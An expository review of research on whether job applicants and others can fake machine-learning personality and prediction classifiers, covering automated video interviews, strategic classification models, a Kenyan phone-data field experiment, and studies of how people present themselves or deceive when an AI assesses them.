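# Can people who know they are being assessed fool machine-learning classifiers of personality?

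## What do personality classifiers measure, and what counts as fooling one?

A personality classifier is a computer model that estimates a person's traits from behaviour, such as the wording of a job application, the sound of a voice in a recorded interview, or years of social media posts. Strictly speaking, a classifier sorts people into classes, such as high or low in extraversion, but the term also covers models that place people on a continuous scale. Most estimate the Big Five, the broad traits that personality psychologists use most widely. Openness is an appetite for ideas, art and novelty; conscientiousness is diligence and order; extraversion is sociability and energy; agreeableness is warmth and cooperation; and neuroticism is a tendency to worry and distress. Researchers often report the opposite of neuroticism, emotional stability. Some researchers prefer a six-trait scheme called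 HEXACO, which adds honesty-humility.

Employers use these models to screen applicants, often through an asynchronous video interview, in which a candidate records answers to preset questions with no interviewer present. *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments* (Hickman, Bosch and colleagues, 2021) cites one vendor that had run over a million automated interviews by mid-2019. Questionnaires are easy to game, since any applicant asked whether they work hard can guess which answer the employer hopes for. Part of the models' appeal is that they work from behaviour, which might be harder to fake. Hickman and colleagues shared this hope, but said nobody yet knew whether people could fake an automated interview too.

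Impression management is psychologists' term for any effort to shape how others see you. Much of it is honest, like choosing your best example when an interviewer asks about teamwork. Faking is the deceptive kind, in which people deliberately change their answers or behaviour to get a particular score. Whether faking has fooled a classifier depends on what the score should match, which depends on how the classifier's makers built it.

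### From a recording to a score

Hickman and colleagues began with people's behaviour in 1,073 usable mock interviews. These came from three samples, one of online workers on Mechanical Turk (a site for small paid tasks) and two of students. Each sample answered different questions. Some participants talked about a dream job, while others described a long-term project they had managed, in response to a question meant to bring out conscientiousness.

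The researchers then added two kinds of ground truth, the measures that a model learns to reproduce. Most participants filled in a Big Five questionnaire about themselves, and at least three trained raters watched each recording and scored the person on a short trait inventory.

Software then turned each recording into cues, meaning measurable features that might be evidence of a trait. It counted words, two-word phrases and categories of words, such as those expressing anxiety. It measured pitch, loudness and speech rate, and it tracked head position and 19 facial muscle movements. The model itself was a weighted sum:

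predicted trait = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is a cue and each b is its weight. The training procedure (elastic net regression) picks the weights that best reproduce the ground truth, with a penalty on large weights that pushes many of them to zero.

With hundreds of cues and only a few hundred people, a model can easily fit chance patterns in the sample, so it has to be tested on people who were not in its training data. The researchers split each sample into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. Within each set of nine, they ran another ten-way split to choose the size of the penalty. In a harsher test, they applied the models from one sample to people in another, who had answered different questions.

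The weights were fairly intuitive. In all three samples, people got higher extraversion scores for saying more, speaking louder and faster, and varying the mouth movement of a smile. Longer words raised conscientiousness scores, and words like "OK" and "yes" lowered them. Talking about helping people raised agreeableness scores. Someone who talks longer and louder therefore gets a higher extraversion score, other cues being equal, whatever their temperament. Whether real applicants can do this with many cues at once has to be tested.

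### Fooled compared with what?

How well Hickman and colleagues' models performed depended heavily on the choice of ground truth. Models trained on raters' judgments correlated .41 with those judgments on average, while models trained on self-reports correlated only .10 with self-reports. On new interview questions, the correlations were .37 and .07.

One reason is that the raters and the model work from the same few minutes of video, whereas a questionnaire asks about a person's life in general. Self-reports also correlated only weakly with raters' scores, from .33 for extraversion down to .09 for conscientiousness. *Affective and interpersonal expression in young adults during simulated interviews* reports a similar result for 55 people in a simulated job interview. Agreement was statistically significant for extraversion (.41) and agreeableness (.33), but not for the other four HEXACO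 traits. The disagreement remains even when the raters know the person. In *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users*, the self-reports of 68 Facebook users correlated about .30 with their friends' ratings of them.

Suppose a shy applicant rehearses for a week, gives a lively, talkative interview, and gets a high extraversion score from the model. If the ground truth is an honest questionnaire, she has fooled the model. If the ground truth is the judgment of people who watched the video, the model has probably done what it was trained to do, because the raters will have found her lively too. If the ground truth is her behavior at work, we can't tell until she starts the job. An employer hiring for sales might be happy with someone who can be outgoing when the job calls for it.

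Employers care most about whether scores predict conduct, which researchers have tested least. Hickman and colleagues could compare their scores only with the high school grades that students reported, which correlated between .09 and .21 with estimated conscientiousness. *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments* comes closest to a workplace test. Its automated interview scores correlated .24 with outcomes in five organisations, but they measured job competencies, not personality traits. Hickman and colleagues suggest that training a model directly on job performance might make it more resistant to faking, but that the model would also copy any bias in supervisors' ratings.

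### How accurate are they before anyone tries to cheat?

One common measure of accuracy in this literature is the correlation, r, which runs from -1 to 1 and shows how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. If both sets are bell-shaped and r = .25, about 58% of the people whom a model puts in the top half belong there, compared with 50% for guessing. At r = .41, about 63% do.

Suppose 20 of 100 people are low in conscientiousness, and a model that sorts people into classes flags 18 people as low, 10 of them correctly. Its plain accuracy is 82%, only two percentage points higher than that of a model that flags nobody. Balanced accuracy averages the success rate within each class, here (10/20 + 72/80)/2 = 70%, against 50% for the model that flags nobody. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between predicted and true classes, with 0 for no relation and 1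 for perfect agreement. In this example it is .42. The AUC applies to models that rank people. An AUC of .75 means that if one person is drawn at random from each class, the model has a 75% chance of ranking the two correctly.

Video models predict observers' ratings of personality better than they predict self-reports. In *Beyond traditional interviews*, Koutsoumpis and colleagues (2024) trained models on 710 mock interviews with questions about extraversion and conscientiousness. The models explained 32% of the variance in observers' ratings of those traits and 12% in self-reports, which corresponds to correlations of roughly .57 and .35. They explained 44% of the variance in ratings of interview performance, which is some reason for caution because applicants prepare to perform well in interviews.

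Personality classifiers get most of their information from words. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *AVI-Personality*, collected videos from 646 people applying for a fictitious management traineeship, and found that models using text, sound and image together only modestly outperformed models using text alone. A meta-analysis of 23 studies, cited in *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits*, found that written text had correlations of .26 to .30 with the Big Five. Another meta-analysis, summarised in *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits*, found correlations of .29 to .40 for social media traces.

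Large language models can now score personality "zero-shot", meaning without training on labelled examples. *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026) tested seven commercial models on people's streams of thought and video diaries. The models' scores agreed with self-reports at least as closely as benchmarks such as other people's ratings did. By contrast, *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* found that zero-shot scoring performed worst on open-ended assessment answers and that customised models did better. The kind of text may explain some of the difference. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025) reviews earlier work in which correlations reached about .44 when a conversation was set up as an assessment, and were lowest when the chatbot acted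 as an ordinary assistant.

Almost all of these figures come from people with little at stake. The large exception is *Machine learning in recruiting* (Grunenberg, Peters and colleagues, 2024), which used the records of 8,313 real applicants to an Australian platform that places students in part-time jobs. Predictions correlated with the applicants' self-reported traits at an average of r = .18 when based on a short free-text answer, .24 when based on CVs, and .25 when based on both.

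We can't treat that .25 as accuracy under honest conditions, because the applicants knew that their material would feed into hiring decisions. They filled in the personality questionnaire during the same sign-up, so they may have flattered themselves somewhat in both. This could lower or raise the correlation. Self-flattery that varies haphazardly from person to person adds noise and lowers it, but if the same people flatter themselves in both places, the model can pick that up and the correlation rises. The questionnaire scores varied less than in the study that first validated the questionnaire. Grunenberg and colleagues attribute this to a highly selected group of students, but flattering answers would also reduce the variation.

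The model may also have relied partly on something other than personality. Applicants' interest in finance correlated only -.13 with their self-reported neuroticism, but -.42 with the combined model's estimate of it. Perhaps finance students write distinctive CVs, and the model used field of study as a proxy for low neuroticism.

A much clearer case of a stand-in comes from a dataset built on the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, a popular questionnaire that sorts people into 16 types and that many personality psychologists distrust. The dataset contains posts by about 8,600 users of an internet forum about personality, with each user labelled by type. Since the users know their types, they often write about them. In *Text speaks louder*, Saeteros, Gallardo-Pujol and Ortiz-Martínez (2025) masked the type names, which made up only 1.6% of the words, and retrained their model. The AUC for telling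 introverts from extraverts fell from .739 to .596, whereas masking the same share of words at random lowered it only to .729. For another pair of types, intuition and sensing, masking the type names lowered the AUC to .565, close to guessing, but accuracy was still 86% because one class heavily outnumbers the other.

Nobody in that study was trying to deceive anyone, but a model that relies so heavily on self-labels would presumably be easy to fool with a false one. The same researchers' Big Five models reached AUCs of only .59 to .64 on a different set of texts, essays in which students wrote down whatever came to mind for 20 minutes. But many of the influential words in those models at least made sense for the trait.

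### Four different kinds of damage

Suppose applicants learn about the scoring, everyone talks and smiles more, and every extraversion score rises by ten points. The scores' correlation with any ground truth does not change. An employer who takes the five highest scorers gets the same five people, but one with a fixed pass mark will pass many who would have failed. *From direct scoring to cue integration* makes the general point that a correlation shows whether a model ranks people correctly, not whether its scores are at the right level.

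In practice, some people will raise their scores more than others, which changes the rank order. Ranks also change somewhat without any faking. Hickman and colleagues had 99 students sit the same interview twice, about two weeks apart on average. Scores from the models trained on raters' judgments correlated .70 between the two occasions for extraversion and only .23 for emotional stability. An experiment that finds changed ranks after people learn about a test therefore needs a comparison group that took it twice without learning about it.

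A change in how people rank lowers a test's validity only if the new ranking matches the ground truth less well than the old one did. Validity is how well a score reflects the trait or predicts the behavior it is meant to capture. If conscientious applicants prepare more thoroughly than careless ones, preparation could even make a test of conscientiousness more valid.

A score can also remain largely valid across the whole group while the wrong people get hired. Suppose an employer hires the top five of 100 applicants, using a score that starts out perfectly valid (r = 1). If three average applicants fake their way to the very top, the correlation across all 100 drops only to about .92, which most researchers would still consider very good, but three of the five people hired are average. The damage is concentrated at the top of the list, where the employer chooses. So a study that reports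 only a rise in average scores, or only a small loss of correlation, doesn't show who would be hired.

### Knowing about the test, wanting to beat it, knowing how

Knowing about an assessment, having a motive to fake it, and knowing how the model works are three separate things. The students in the study by Hickman and colleagues knew that they were recording mock interviews. They also had some motive, since many prepared at length or re-recorded their answers, sometimes three times or more, to make a better impression. Zhang and colleagues allowed their participants only one take. The Australian applicants were applying for real jobs, but the researchers trained the models afterwards, on records the platform already held, so no applicant could have tailored a CV to them. The forum users knew a lot about personality types but had no evident reason to mislead a classifier.

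People trying to fool a classifier vary in how much they know about it. Anyone can guess that extraverts talk more, and the extraversion models gave weight to this, so an applicant could produce the right cues by acting extraverted without having heard of the model. Other cues are much harder to guess, such as a particular pairing of stretched and parted lips that counted against emotional stability. The extreme case is an adversarial attack, in which someone deliberately alters an input to make a model misclassify it, usually with detailed knowledge of the model or many chances to query it. Hickman and colleagues called for tests of both ordinary faking and adversarial inputs. When the scorer is a commercial language model of the kind Wright and colleagues used, an applicant can run a draft answer through the same model at home and see how it scores.

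## Why would a score lose accuracy once people know it is being taken?

A model's accuracy in testing reliably predicts its future accuracy only if the people it scores later behave like the people in its training data. Once a score decides who gets a job or a school place, people have a reason to behave differently. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) modelled the problem as a mathematical game in *Strategic Classification*, which gave its name to a field of research.

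Their opening example is a school that chooses its pupils by the number of books they have at home. This could work in theory, because children whose parents own many books tend to do well at school. But books are fairly cheap, so parents who knew about the rule could fill an attic with unread ones before the admissions decision. The number of books would then be a much weaker guide to how well a child will do there.

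### The game

The assessor, whom Hardt and colleagues call Jury, moves first and publishes a classifier f. For any set of cues, f gives either +1 (accept) or -1 (reject). The person, called Contestant, has honest cues x and can change them to some other set y, at a cost c(x, y). Contestant's best response is the y with the highest value of

f(y) - c(x, y)

A person who goes from -1 to +1 gains 2 units. If staying put loses nothing, a rejected person changes their cues only if they can reach an acceptable set by losing less than 2 units, and then picks the set that loses them the least. The assessor tries to maximize the share of people whose label matches their original cues after everyone has had the chance to change.

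Suppose an employer accepts everyone with an extraversion score of at least 60. Getting the job is worth $500 to each applicant, and raising the score by one point takes $50 worth of effort in rehearsal and performance. An applicant with an honest score of 53 needs seven more points, which take $350 worth of effort, so she gains $150 by faking. An applicant at 47 would need 13 more points, or $650 worth of effort, so he interviews naturally and is rejected. An applicant at 65 has no reason to fake. Everyone with an honest score between 50 and 60 ends up at exactly 60, and the employer can't tell them apart from each other or from applicants whose honest score is 60.

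An employer who expects this can raise the cutoff to 70. Inflating a score to 70 is then worth the effort only for people with honest scores above 60, so almost exactly the right people pass. But applicants with honest scores between 60 and 70 have to inflate their scores to get a job they would have got honestly under the old cutoff.

This remedy works because everyone in the example has the same costs. Suppose half the applicants are natural performers who pay $50 to raise their score by a point, and the other half pay $100. The natural performers can afford to gain ten points and the others only five, so no single cutoff is right for both groups. A cutoff of 70 turns away some of the others, those with honest scores between 60 and 65, while a cutoff of 65 lets in natural performers with honest scores between 55 and 60.

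Hardt and colleagues proved that an assessor can efficiently learn a nearly optimal rule for a broad family of costs, including the constant cost per point in this example. For costs in general, they proved that even coming close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. On data about spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, their approach was more accurate than a standard classifier even with only a little gaming.

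### Changing a cue without changing the trait

Buying unread books and studying for an entrance exam both raise a child's score, but only studying teaches the child something, which is what the school cares about. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) treats this as a question of cause and effect. An assessor wants people to put their effort into features that cause the outcome, and people need to know both what the classifier weighs and which features affect which others.

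Most of the cues a personality classifier uses are effects of the trait, if they are connected to it at all. Extraverts, for example, talk more because they are extraverted. A quiet applicant who talks more for ten minutes gets a higher score without becoming more extraverted, so nearly anything she does to raise her score on the day counts as gaming. There is a partial exception if the employer cares about job performance, because someone who practises giving clear, organised answers may also get a little better at giving them to customers.

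Hardt and colleagues judge accuracy against what people were like before they changed anything. This standard suits a model trained on honest questionnaire answers better than one trained on observers' ratings.

### When faking harms validity

Whether faking lowers a score's correlation with a trait depends on who fakes and by how much. Suppose people's honest scores S correlate 0.30 with a trait T, which is at the top of the range that the meta-analysis of written text found. Put both on a scale with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation (SD) of 1, so that their covariance is also 0.30. Let F be the number of points that faking adds to a person's score. The employer sees only the total, S + F, and its correlation with the trait is

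r = (0.30 + cov(F, T)) / SD(S + F)

If everyone adds the same amount, F is a constant. It doesn't covary with the trait or change the spread of scores, so r is still 0.30/1 = 0.30.

Suppose some people fake a lot and others hardly at all, for reasons that have nothing to do with the trait or their honest scores. The covariance of F and T is then zero, so the top of the fraction stays at 0.30. But if faking varies as much as the honest scores do, the variance of the total doubles from 1 to 2, and r falls to 0.30/√2, or about 0.21.

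Finally, suppose that people who are lower on the trait fake more, with each SD lower on the trait bringing 0.30 of an SD more faking. Then F = k - 0.30T, where k is the average amount of faking. The covariance of F and T is -0.30, which cancels the 0.30 already there:

r = (0.30 - 0.30) / √(1 + 0.09 - 0.18) = 0

People one SD below average on the trait would have scored 0.30 below average if they had been honest, but their extra faking adds exactly 0.30. The score therefore no longer has any linear correlation with the trait.

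A little faking can remove the whole correlation if people low on the trait fake more. The faking that did so had a variance of only 0.09, whereas faking unrelated to the trait had a variance of 1 and removed less than a third of the correlation. So little is enough because the score is only weakly correlated with the trait to begin with. If the tendency to fake rose any more steeply among people low on the trait, the correlation would turn negative, and the employer would do better to hire the lowest scorers.

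By the same arithmetic, faking can also help the employer. If each SD *higher* on the trait brings 0.30 of an SD more faking, perhaps because conscientious people rehearse more, the correlation rises to 0.60/√1.27, or about 0.53.

It isn't obvious which pattern of faking to expect for personality. If there is a cutoff, people who would pass honestly gain nothing by faking, so faking should be concentrated among those who would score lower. Difficulty may have the opposite effect, since a very shy person probably finds it harder to sound outgoing for ten minutes than a mildly shy person does, and may not try.

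### A field test in Kenya

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight's *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) reported the first field experiment they knew of on a model designed to withstand this sort of gaming. Their 2025 revision, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, gives slightly different figures.

The setting was Nairobi, where many people borrow through phone apps that decide on loans by analysing how applicants use their phones. Some borrowers have learned to exploit these apps. Björkegren and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report of a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's decisions for several months, then took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

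The researchers couldn't make loans themselves, so they built an app that paid small rewards. They recruited 1,557 adults with smartphones. The app ran in the background and recorded over 1,000 features of phone use, such as the number of calls and texts. Each week it offered the participant a "challenge".

In control weeks, participants used their phones as usual, and the researchers recorded their natural behaviour. In other weeks, the app offered a reward for changing one specific behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The researchers randomly varied which behaviour they rewarded and how much they paid, so they could estimate how hard each behaviour was to change.

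They assumed that small changes are easy and larger ones get steadily harder, with a cost in cents of ½ × c × (change)². If a rule pays b cents per unit of a behaviour, the best response is to change that behaviour by b/c. They estimated c at 0.03 for sending a text, 0.48 for making a call, and 1.11 for receiving one, which depends partly on other people. For raising the average length of one's calls by a second, the estimate was over three million, which means participants hardly responded to that incentive.

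People also differed in gaming ability, and someone at the 90th percentile found it about twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th. In the researchers' model, if everyone found it equally hard, a given rule would shift everyone by the same amount and leave their ranks unchanged. Differences in difficulty add variation, like the unrelated faking that cut the correlation to 0.21.

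The last stage resembled the use of a real classifier. Participants might hear that they could earn up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app guessed from their phone use that they were a high earner. Other challenges included looking intelligent or looking like someone with many friends. The researchers randomly varied the kind of model and whether participants knew only the target or also saw the exact formula, with a calculator that showed what different behaviour would earn.

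The ordinary model was LASSO, a standard method that picks the few cues that best predict the outcome. The cost-aware model chose weights to minimize error after people had responded to them. For income, the ordinary model deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent, which by the b/c formula would lead a typical participant to send about 11 fewer texts a week. The cost-aware model deducted only 0.107 cents, which would lead to about three fewer. It also put slightly less weight on outgoing calls, which are harder to change, and replaced incoming texts with evening texts.

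The researchers measured error as the typical gap between what the app paid people and what it should have paid them, given their true characteristics. The errors across all the targets were as follows.

| | Ordinary model | Cost-aware model |
|---|---|---|
| Control weeks, nothing to gain | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Reward offered, formula secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Reward offered, formula disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

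Disclosing the formula raised the ordinary model's error by 23%. Switching to the cost-aware model at the same time would have kept the increase to 9.3%. The cost-aware model's error was 11% smaller than the ordinary model's when the formula was disclosed, a statistically significant difference, but only 2% smaller when the formula was secret, which could easily have been chance.

For personality assessment, I would look first at the ordinary model's error under secrecy.

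Participants knew that the app was assessing them and what it was looking for, and they stood to gain by fooling it, yet the error was only about 3% higher than in control weeks. They seem to have guessed badly which behaviours the formula paid for. When the formula was secret, only 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour across all the targets went in the direction it paid for, compared with 75.4% when it was disclosed. Most of these individual estimates were too imprecise to be statistically significant, though.

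The experiment has other limits as evidence about personality classifiers. None of the targets was a Big Five trait. Even without gaming, the models explained only about 3% of the variation in income and intelligence, so they had little accuracy to lose. Each formula used at most three cues, which made a disclosed formula unusually easy to follow. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) also favoured targets for which the two models differed noticeably. They acknowledge in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* that this tends to select formulas that are more sensitive to manipulation than a random choice would be.

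### People who have to guess the rule

Hardt and colleagues assume that people know the classifier exactly. Job applicants rarely do, and a weighted sum of several hundred cues would be hard to act on even if an employer published it. Even people who know the true weights often use them poorly.

Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, showed 100 people a bar chart of the weights in a model that predicted college admission. Participants had to divide ten hours of preparation between either two or four parts of an application, with diminishing returns to time spent on any one part. Of the 27 people given two parts with similar weights, 21 found a best answer, but only one of the 24 given four parts with unequal weights did. On average, that second group spent about four hours too few on the interview, the most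 important part, and 18 of them spent time on a LinkedIn profile when the best answer was to spend none. The participants were advising an imaginary relative for an hourly wage, so people with a real job at stake might take more care.

Such mistakes can help or hurt the assessor. Ebrahimi and colleagues show mathematically that people who misjudge the weights may do too little to reach the cutoff, or more than they need to. The assessor benefits if most of those who fall short are unqualified, but if most are qualified, the assessor would have been better off had people gamed the score well.

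Secrecy can backfire in a similar way. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) defines the "price of opacity" as the extra error that a gaming-resistant classifier makes when people have to estimate the rule instead of seeing it, and gives a condition under which this price is positive. This could happen to the employer who raised the cutoff from 60 to 70. An applicant with an honest score of 63 deserves to pass, but if she thinks the cutoff is still 60, she gives her natural interview and fails. In Kenya, however, secrecy was better on accuracy alone, since even the cost-aware model had a smaller error when its formula was secret.

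Hardt and colleagues point out that a rule may not stay secret, because information leaks and outsiders can often work out a classifier from its decisions. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) models people who can't see the current rule and respond to what they have observed in the past. An applicant whose friends have already taken the same automated interview is in roughly this position.

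An assessor can also reveal part of the rule. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) describes a model by Hikri and Rosenfeld in which the assessor publishes a set of possible classifiers, one of which is real, and people game the assessment only if they can satisfy all of them. Suppose an applicant values a job at $500 and could fake either talkativeness or a rich vocabulary for $300. If she knew which one counted, she would fake it. If she doesn't know, she has to fake both to be safe, which costs $600, so she doesn't bother. This depends on her being very cautious, since someone more willing to take risks might fake only one.

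If everyone responded optimally, scores would also show patterns that real data often lack. In the cutoff example, nobody would score between 50 and 60, and many people would score exactly 60. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* shows that abrupt jumps of this kind are unavoidable in the standard model, even if changing a score is harder for some people than for others or people respond only approximately optimally.

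The assumption that the assessor knows people's costs is just as doubtful. *Oneshot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (2024) notes that most work in the field relies on it. Björkegren and colleagues needed months of randomised payments to estimate the costs of changing a few dozen phone behaviours. When they asked 171 people, including researchers in related fields, to predict how Kenyans would respond to such payments, the costs implied by the answers correlated only 0.30 with the measured ones and were generally too low. An employer would need similar estimates for speaking faster, smiling more or choosing longer words. The Kenyan figures can't be used instead, because they describe changes that people kept up over a week of ordinary life, and an interview may last only ten minutes.

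## Do people behave differently when they know a machine will judge them?

People who expect an AI to assess them present themselves as more analytical and less intuitive than people who expect a human to do it. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) found this in twelve studies with 13,342 participants, reported in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, and call it the AI assessment effect. Few job applicants see the formula that scores them, so most have to guess what it rewards, and the researchers found that people tend to make the same guess.

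In one experiment, 513 people imagined applying to a fictitious college that would assess how they approached a task. Half read that an AI would assess them and half that a person would, and nobody was told what the task was. They then rated themselves from 1 to 7 on statements such as "I would figure things out logically" and "I would go by what felt good to me". On average, the AI group rated themselves higher than the other group on the analytical statements (6.00 against 5.59) and lower on the intuitive ones (4.20 against 4.82). Both differences are a little over 0.4 of a standard deviation.

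Another experiment included people who described themselves with no mention of an assessment. They averaged 5.42 on the analytical scale, compared with 5.60 for people who expected a human assessor and 5.85 for people who expected an AI. Expecting either assessor shifted people's answers, but expecting an AI shifted them more than twice as much. Goergen and colleagues treat the unassessed answers as an approximation of the truth, though people can flatter themselves in an anonymous survey too.

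The analytical scale doesn't measure any Big Five trait, but some exploratory results from the same experiment are closer to personality. People rated themselves lower on creativity, risk-taking, effort, and ethical and social considerations when they expected an AI rather than a human to assess them. The lower effort ratings are odd, since job applicants normally want to look hard-working. Perhaps participants thought that looking hard-working wouldn't affect an AI's assessment.

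On a rating scale, people can claim to be analytical without playing down their intuition, so the researchers also asked 1,789 participants to rank eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, from most to least like them. They truthfully told participants that the result would decide whether they got into a pool of research participants. The ranks of the four analytical attributes add up to 10 if all four are at the top, 18 for an even mix, and 26 if all four are at the bottom. The median was 18 for people who expected a human assessor and 16 for people who expected an algorithm. Moving one analytical attribute above two intuitive ones would produce that difference. The effect was statistically significant but small (r = .11).

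The effect didn't depend much on who the participants were. In a sample of 1,166 people chosen to represent the US population by age, gender and ethnicity, people who knew a lot about AI shifted about as much as people who knew little. Younger people shifted more than older ones. Less agreeable people may also have shifted more, but that result fell just short of statistical significance. With more than a dozen characteristics tested, one or two such results could easily occur by chance. Whether agreeableness affects the shift is worth settling, because a shift that depends on a trait can distort a measure of that trait.

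### Evidence from real applicants

Goergen and colleagues also posted two advertisements for an event planner on the freelance site Upwork, identical except for whether an AI or a human would assess the applications. The 278 applicants in the final sample rated themselves from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical), averaging 4.41 for the AI and 4.02 for the human. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = .042), and the researchers couldn't guarantee that the two groups were random. The question's wording also openly invited impression management, because applicants had to describe themselves "to convince" the assessor.

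The other field evidence comes from Equalture, a company that assesses job applicants with games. It hadn't told applicants who or what was assessing them, but most of the 1,421 who answered a short survey suspected that it was mainly an algorithm. The more strongly they suspected this, the more they said they had adjusted their behaviour. But the correlation was only .12, and it may exist because people who adjust a lot think harder about who is watching them. The survey also didn't show what they had changed.

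### Changing people's beliefs about the machine

Goergen and colleagues propose that people present themselves as more analytical to an AI because of a lay belief, an everyday theory that may or may not be true, that AI values analysis over feeling. In the college experiment, participants did rate analytical qualities as more important to the AI's assessment than to the human's, by 5.79 to 4.19 on a seven-point scale. But a correlation between this belief and how people present themselves is weak evidence of cause, so the researchers ran two more experiments in which they tried to change the belief.

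The first experiment had 2,321 participants. Before the ranking task, one group had to write down why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong. Their median total was 20, the same as for people who expected a human, while people who expected an algorithm and did no writing had a median of 18. In the second experiment, with 2,370 participants, one group had to write down why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition. This reversed the effect, with a median of 21 for that group, compared with 19 for the ordinary algorithm group and 20 for the human group.

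These experiments are much better evidence for the lay belief than the correlation, but behaviour changed more than the belief did. The first writing task closed the whole gap in behaviour in the main experiment, but a separate test found that it closed only about half the gap between what people believed about algorithms and what they believed about human assessors. The second task closed the gap in beliefs and reversed the gap in behaviour. Some participants probably took the writing task as a hint about how to present themselves. Many also quit when they reached it. In the first experiment, 196 people dropped out of the writing group, compared with 27 and 28 in the other two, so those who stayed may have been unusually willing to follow instructions.

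Still, a sentence or two about what a machine can do changed how people described themselves to it. Employers will have to write more such sentences as disclosure laws spread. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires organisations to tell people about the capabilities and limits of high-risk systems, which include AI assessment. Many employers also say that a human makes the final decision. When Goergen and colleagues tested this kind of notice on 2,330 people, the median was 19, compared with 18 for AI alone and 20 for a human alone.

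### Would different people get the job?

About 390 participants completed the analytical scale twice, at least four days apart, once to be assessed by an AI and once by a human. Their average score was 6.00 for the AI and 5.52 for the human. Goergen and colleagues found that if an employer accepted everyone with a score above 6, then 27% of all participants would get the job under AI assessment but not under human assessment.

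The 27% is a share of all participants, whether or not they were selected. If about half of the participants pass under AI assessment, as an average of 6.00 suggests, then more than half of those who pass would have failed with a human assessor.

The 27% figure depends on the cutoff of 6. The researchers report similar patterns with other cutoffs, but most people scored close to 6, so even a small shift moves many of them across it. By a rough calculation from the reported averages and the reported variability in how much people changed, about 30% of people would pass only under AI assessment with a cutoff of 6, close to the actual 27%. That share would be about 22% with a cutoff of 5 and only 6% with a cutoff of 4, where almost everyone would pass either way. The calculation assumes bell-shaped scores with a standard deviation of 1, which is close to what the study's other results imply.

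People also give somewhat different answers whenever they fill in a questionnaire twice. On the same assumptions, if the assessor made no difference, between 17% and 20% of people would still pass with the AI assessor and fail with the human one, and just as many would do the reverse. So the assessor accounts for only part of the 27%. Participants who faced the same kind of assessor both times changed their answers less than those who switched, which is better evidence that the assessor matters.

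### Do people lie more to a machine, or less?

Most people are analytical about some things and intuitive about others, so they can emphasise their analytical side without being dishonest. Other researchers have studied deception directly, and their results conflict.

Langer, König and Hemsing (2020), in *Is anybody listening?*, had 124 people, mostly German students, record spoken answers in an online mock interview. Half learned beforehand that a computer would evaluate their answers, and the others expected a human rater. The computer group reported using less deceptive impression management. They also gave shorter answers and felt they had fewer opportunities to perform.

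Suen and Hung (2025), in *Comparing job applicant deception in asynchronous vs synchronous video interviews*, ran a field study with 144 pairs of interviewees and interviewers. Some interviews were live and others recorded, and some in each format used AI to help with the assessment. The AI reduced only one form of deception, extensive image creation, or outright invention such as made-up experience. People in recorded interviews used less of every kind of deception than people in live ones.

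However, Agnihotri and Bhattacharya (2025), in *Do job candidates fake to AI?*, found that an AI interviewer increased people's intention to fake. Yang, Zhang and Xie, in *The Impact of AI Interviews on Candidates' Deceptive Impression Management*, found an effect in the same direction when they gave 200 people a scenario about an interview with either an AI or a human.

| | Setting | Comparison | Measure of deception | Effect of AI |
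|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langer and colleagues | Mock recorded interview | Computer or human rater | Self-report afterwards | Less deception |
| Suen and Hung (2025) | Field study, live or recorded interviews | With or without AI-assisted assessment | Self-report and interviewers' impressions | Less outright invention |
| Agnihotri and Bhattacharya | Study of intentions | AI or human interviewer | Intention to fake | More |
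| Yang and colleagues | Imagined interview | AI or human interview | Deceptive tendency | More |

A study of video interviews by Lakhiwal and colleagues, described in the University of Georgia's *Interviewing with AI?*, found that candidates embellished more when they knew an AI would evaluate them. Suen also co-authored that study. Its finding conflicts with the pattern the table suggests, that people say they would lie to a machine but lie less when they actually meet one, perhaps because lying convincingly takes more effort than intending to lie.

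Differences in stakes don't explain the conflict either. Neither the German mock interview nor the imagined one could lead to a job, yet the results went in opposite directions.

A more promising explanation is that an AI interviewer might make people more willing to lie but give them fewer opportunities to do it. Orji (2025), in *How asynchronous video interview design features influence interviewees' experience*, draws on earlier research to distinguish the willingness, capacity and opportunity that people need to manage an impression. An interviewer who nods and asks follow-up questions draws out longer stories, which leave more room for exaggeration. This would fit the shorter answers that Langer and colleagues found. It also fits another of Orji's experiments, which limited answers to one, three or five minutes. The time limit affected *honest* impression management by changing how long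 people spoke. If deception works the same way, the German students may have lied less mainly because their answers were shorter.

Fear of getting caught may also affect how people behave. In Agnihotri and Bhattacharya's data, the effect of the AI interviewer worked through people's beliefs about how well AI detects faking compared with humans, presumably because they expected it to do worse. People who thought a computer was a good lie detector should behave in the opposite way, which could explain the German result. But this explanation can fit any result if we can assume whatever beliefs we need. To test it, researchers would have to randomly vary people's beliefs about lie detection, as Goergen and colleagues did with beliefs about analysis. Agnihotri and Bhattacharya took a step towards this by studying warnings from a company's chief executive or head of human resources, and found that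 a warning changed the strength of the effect.

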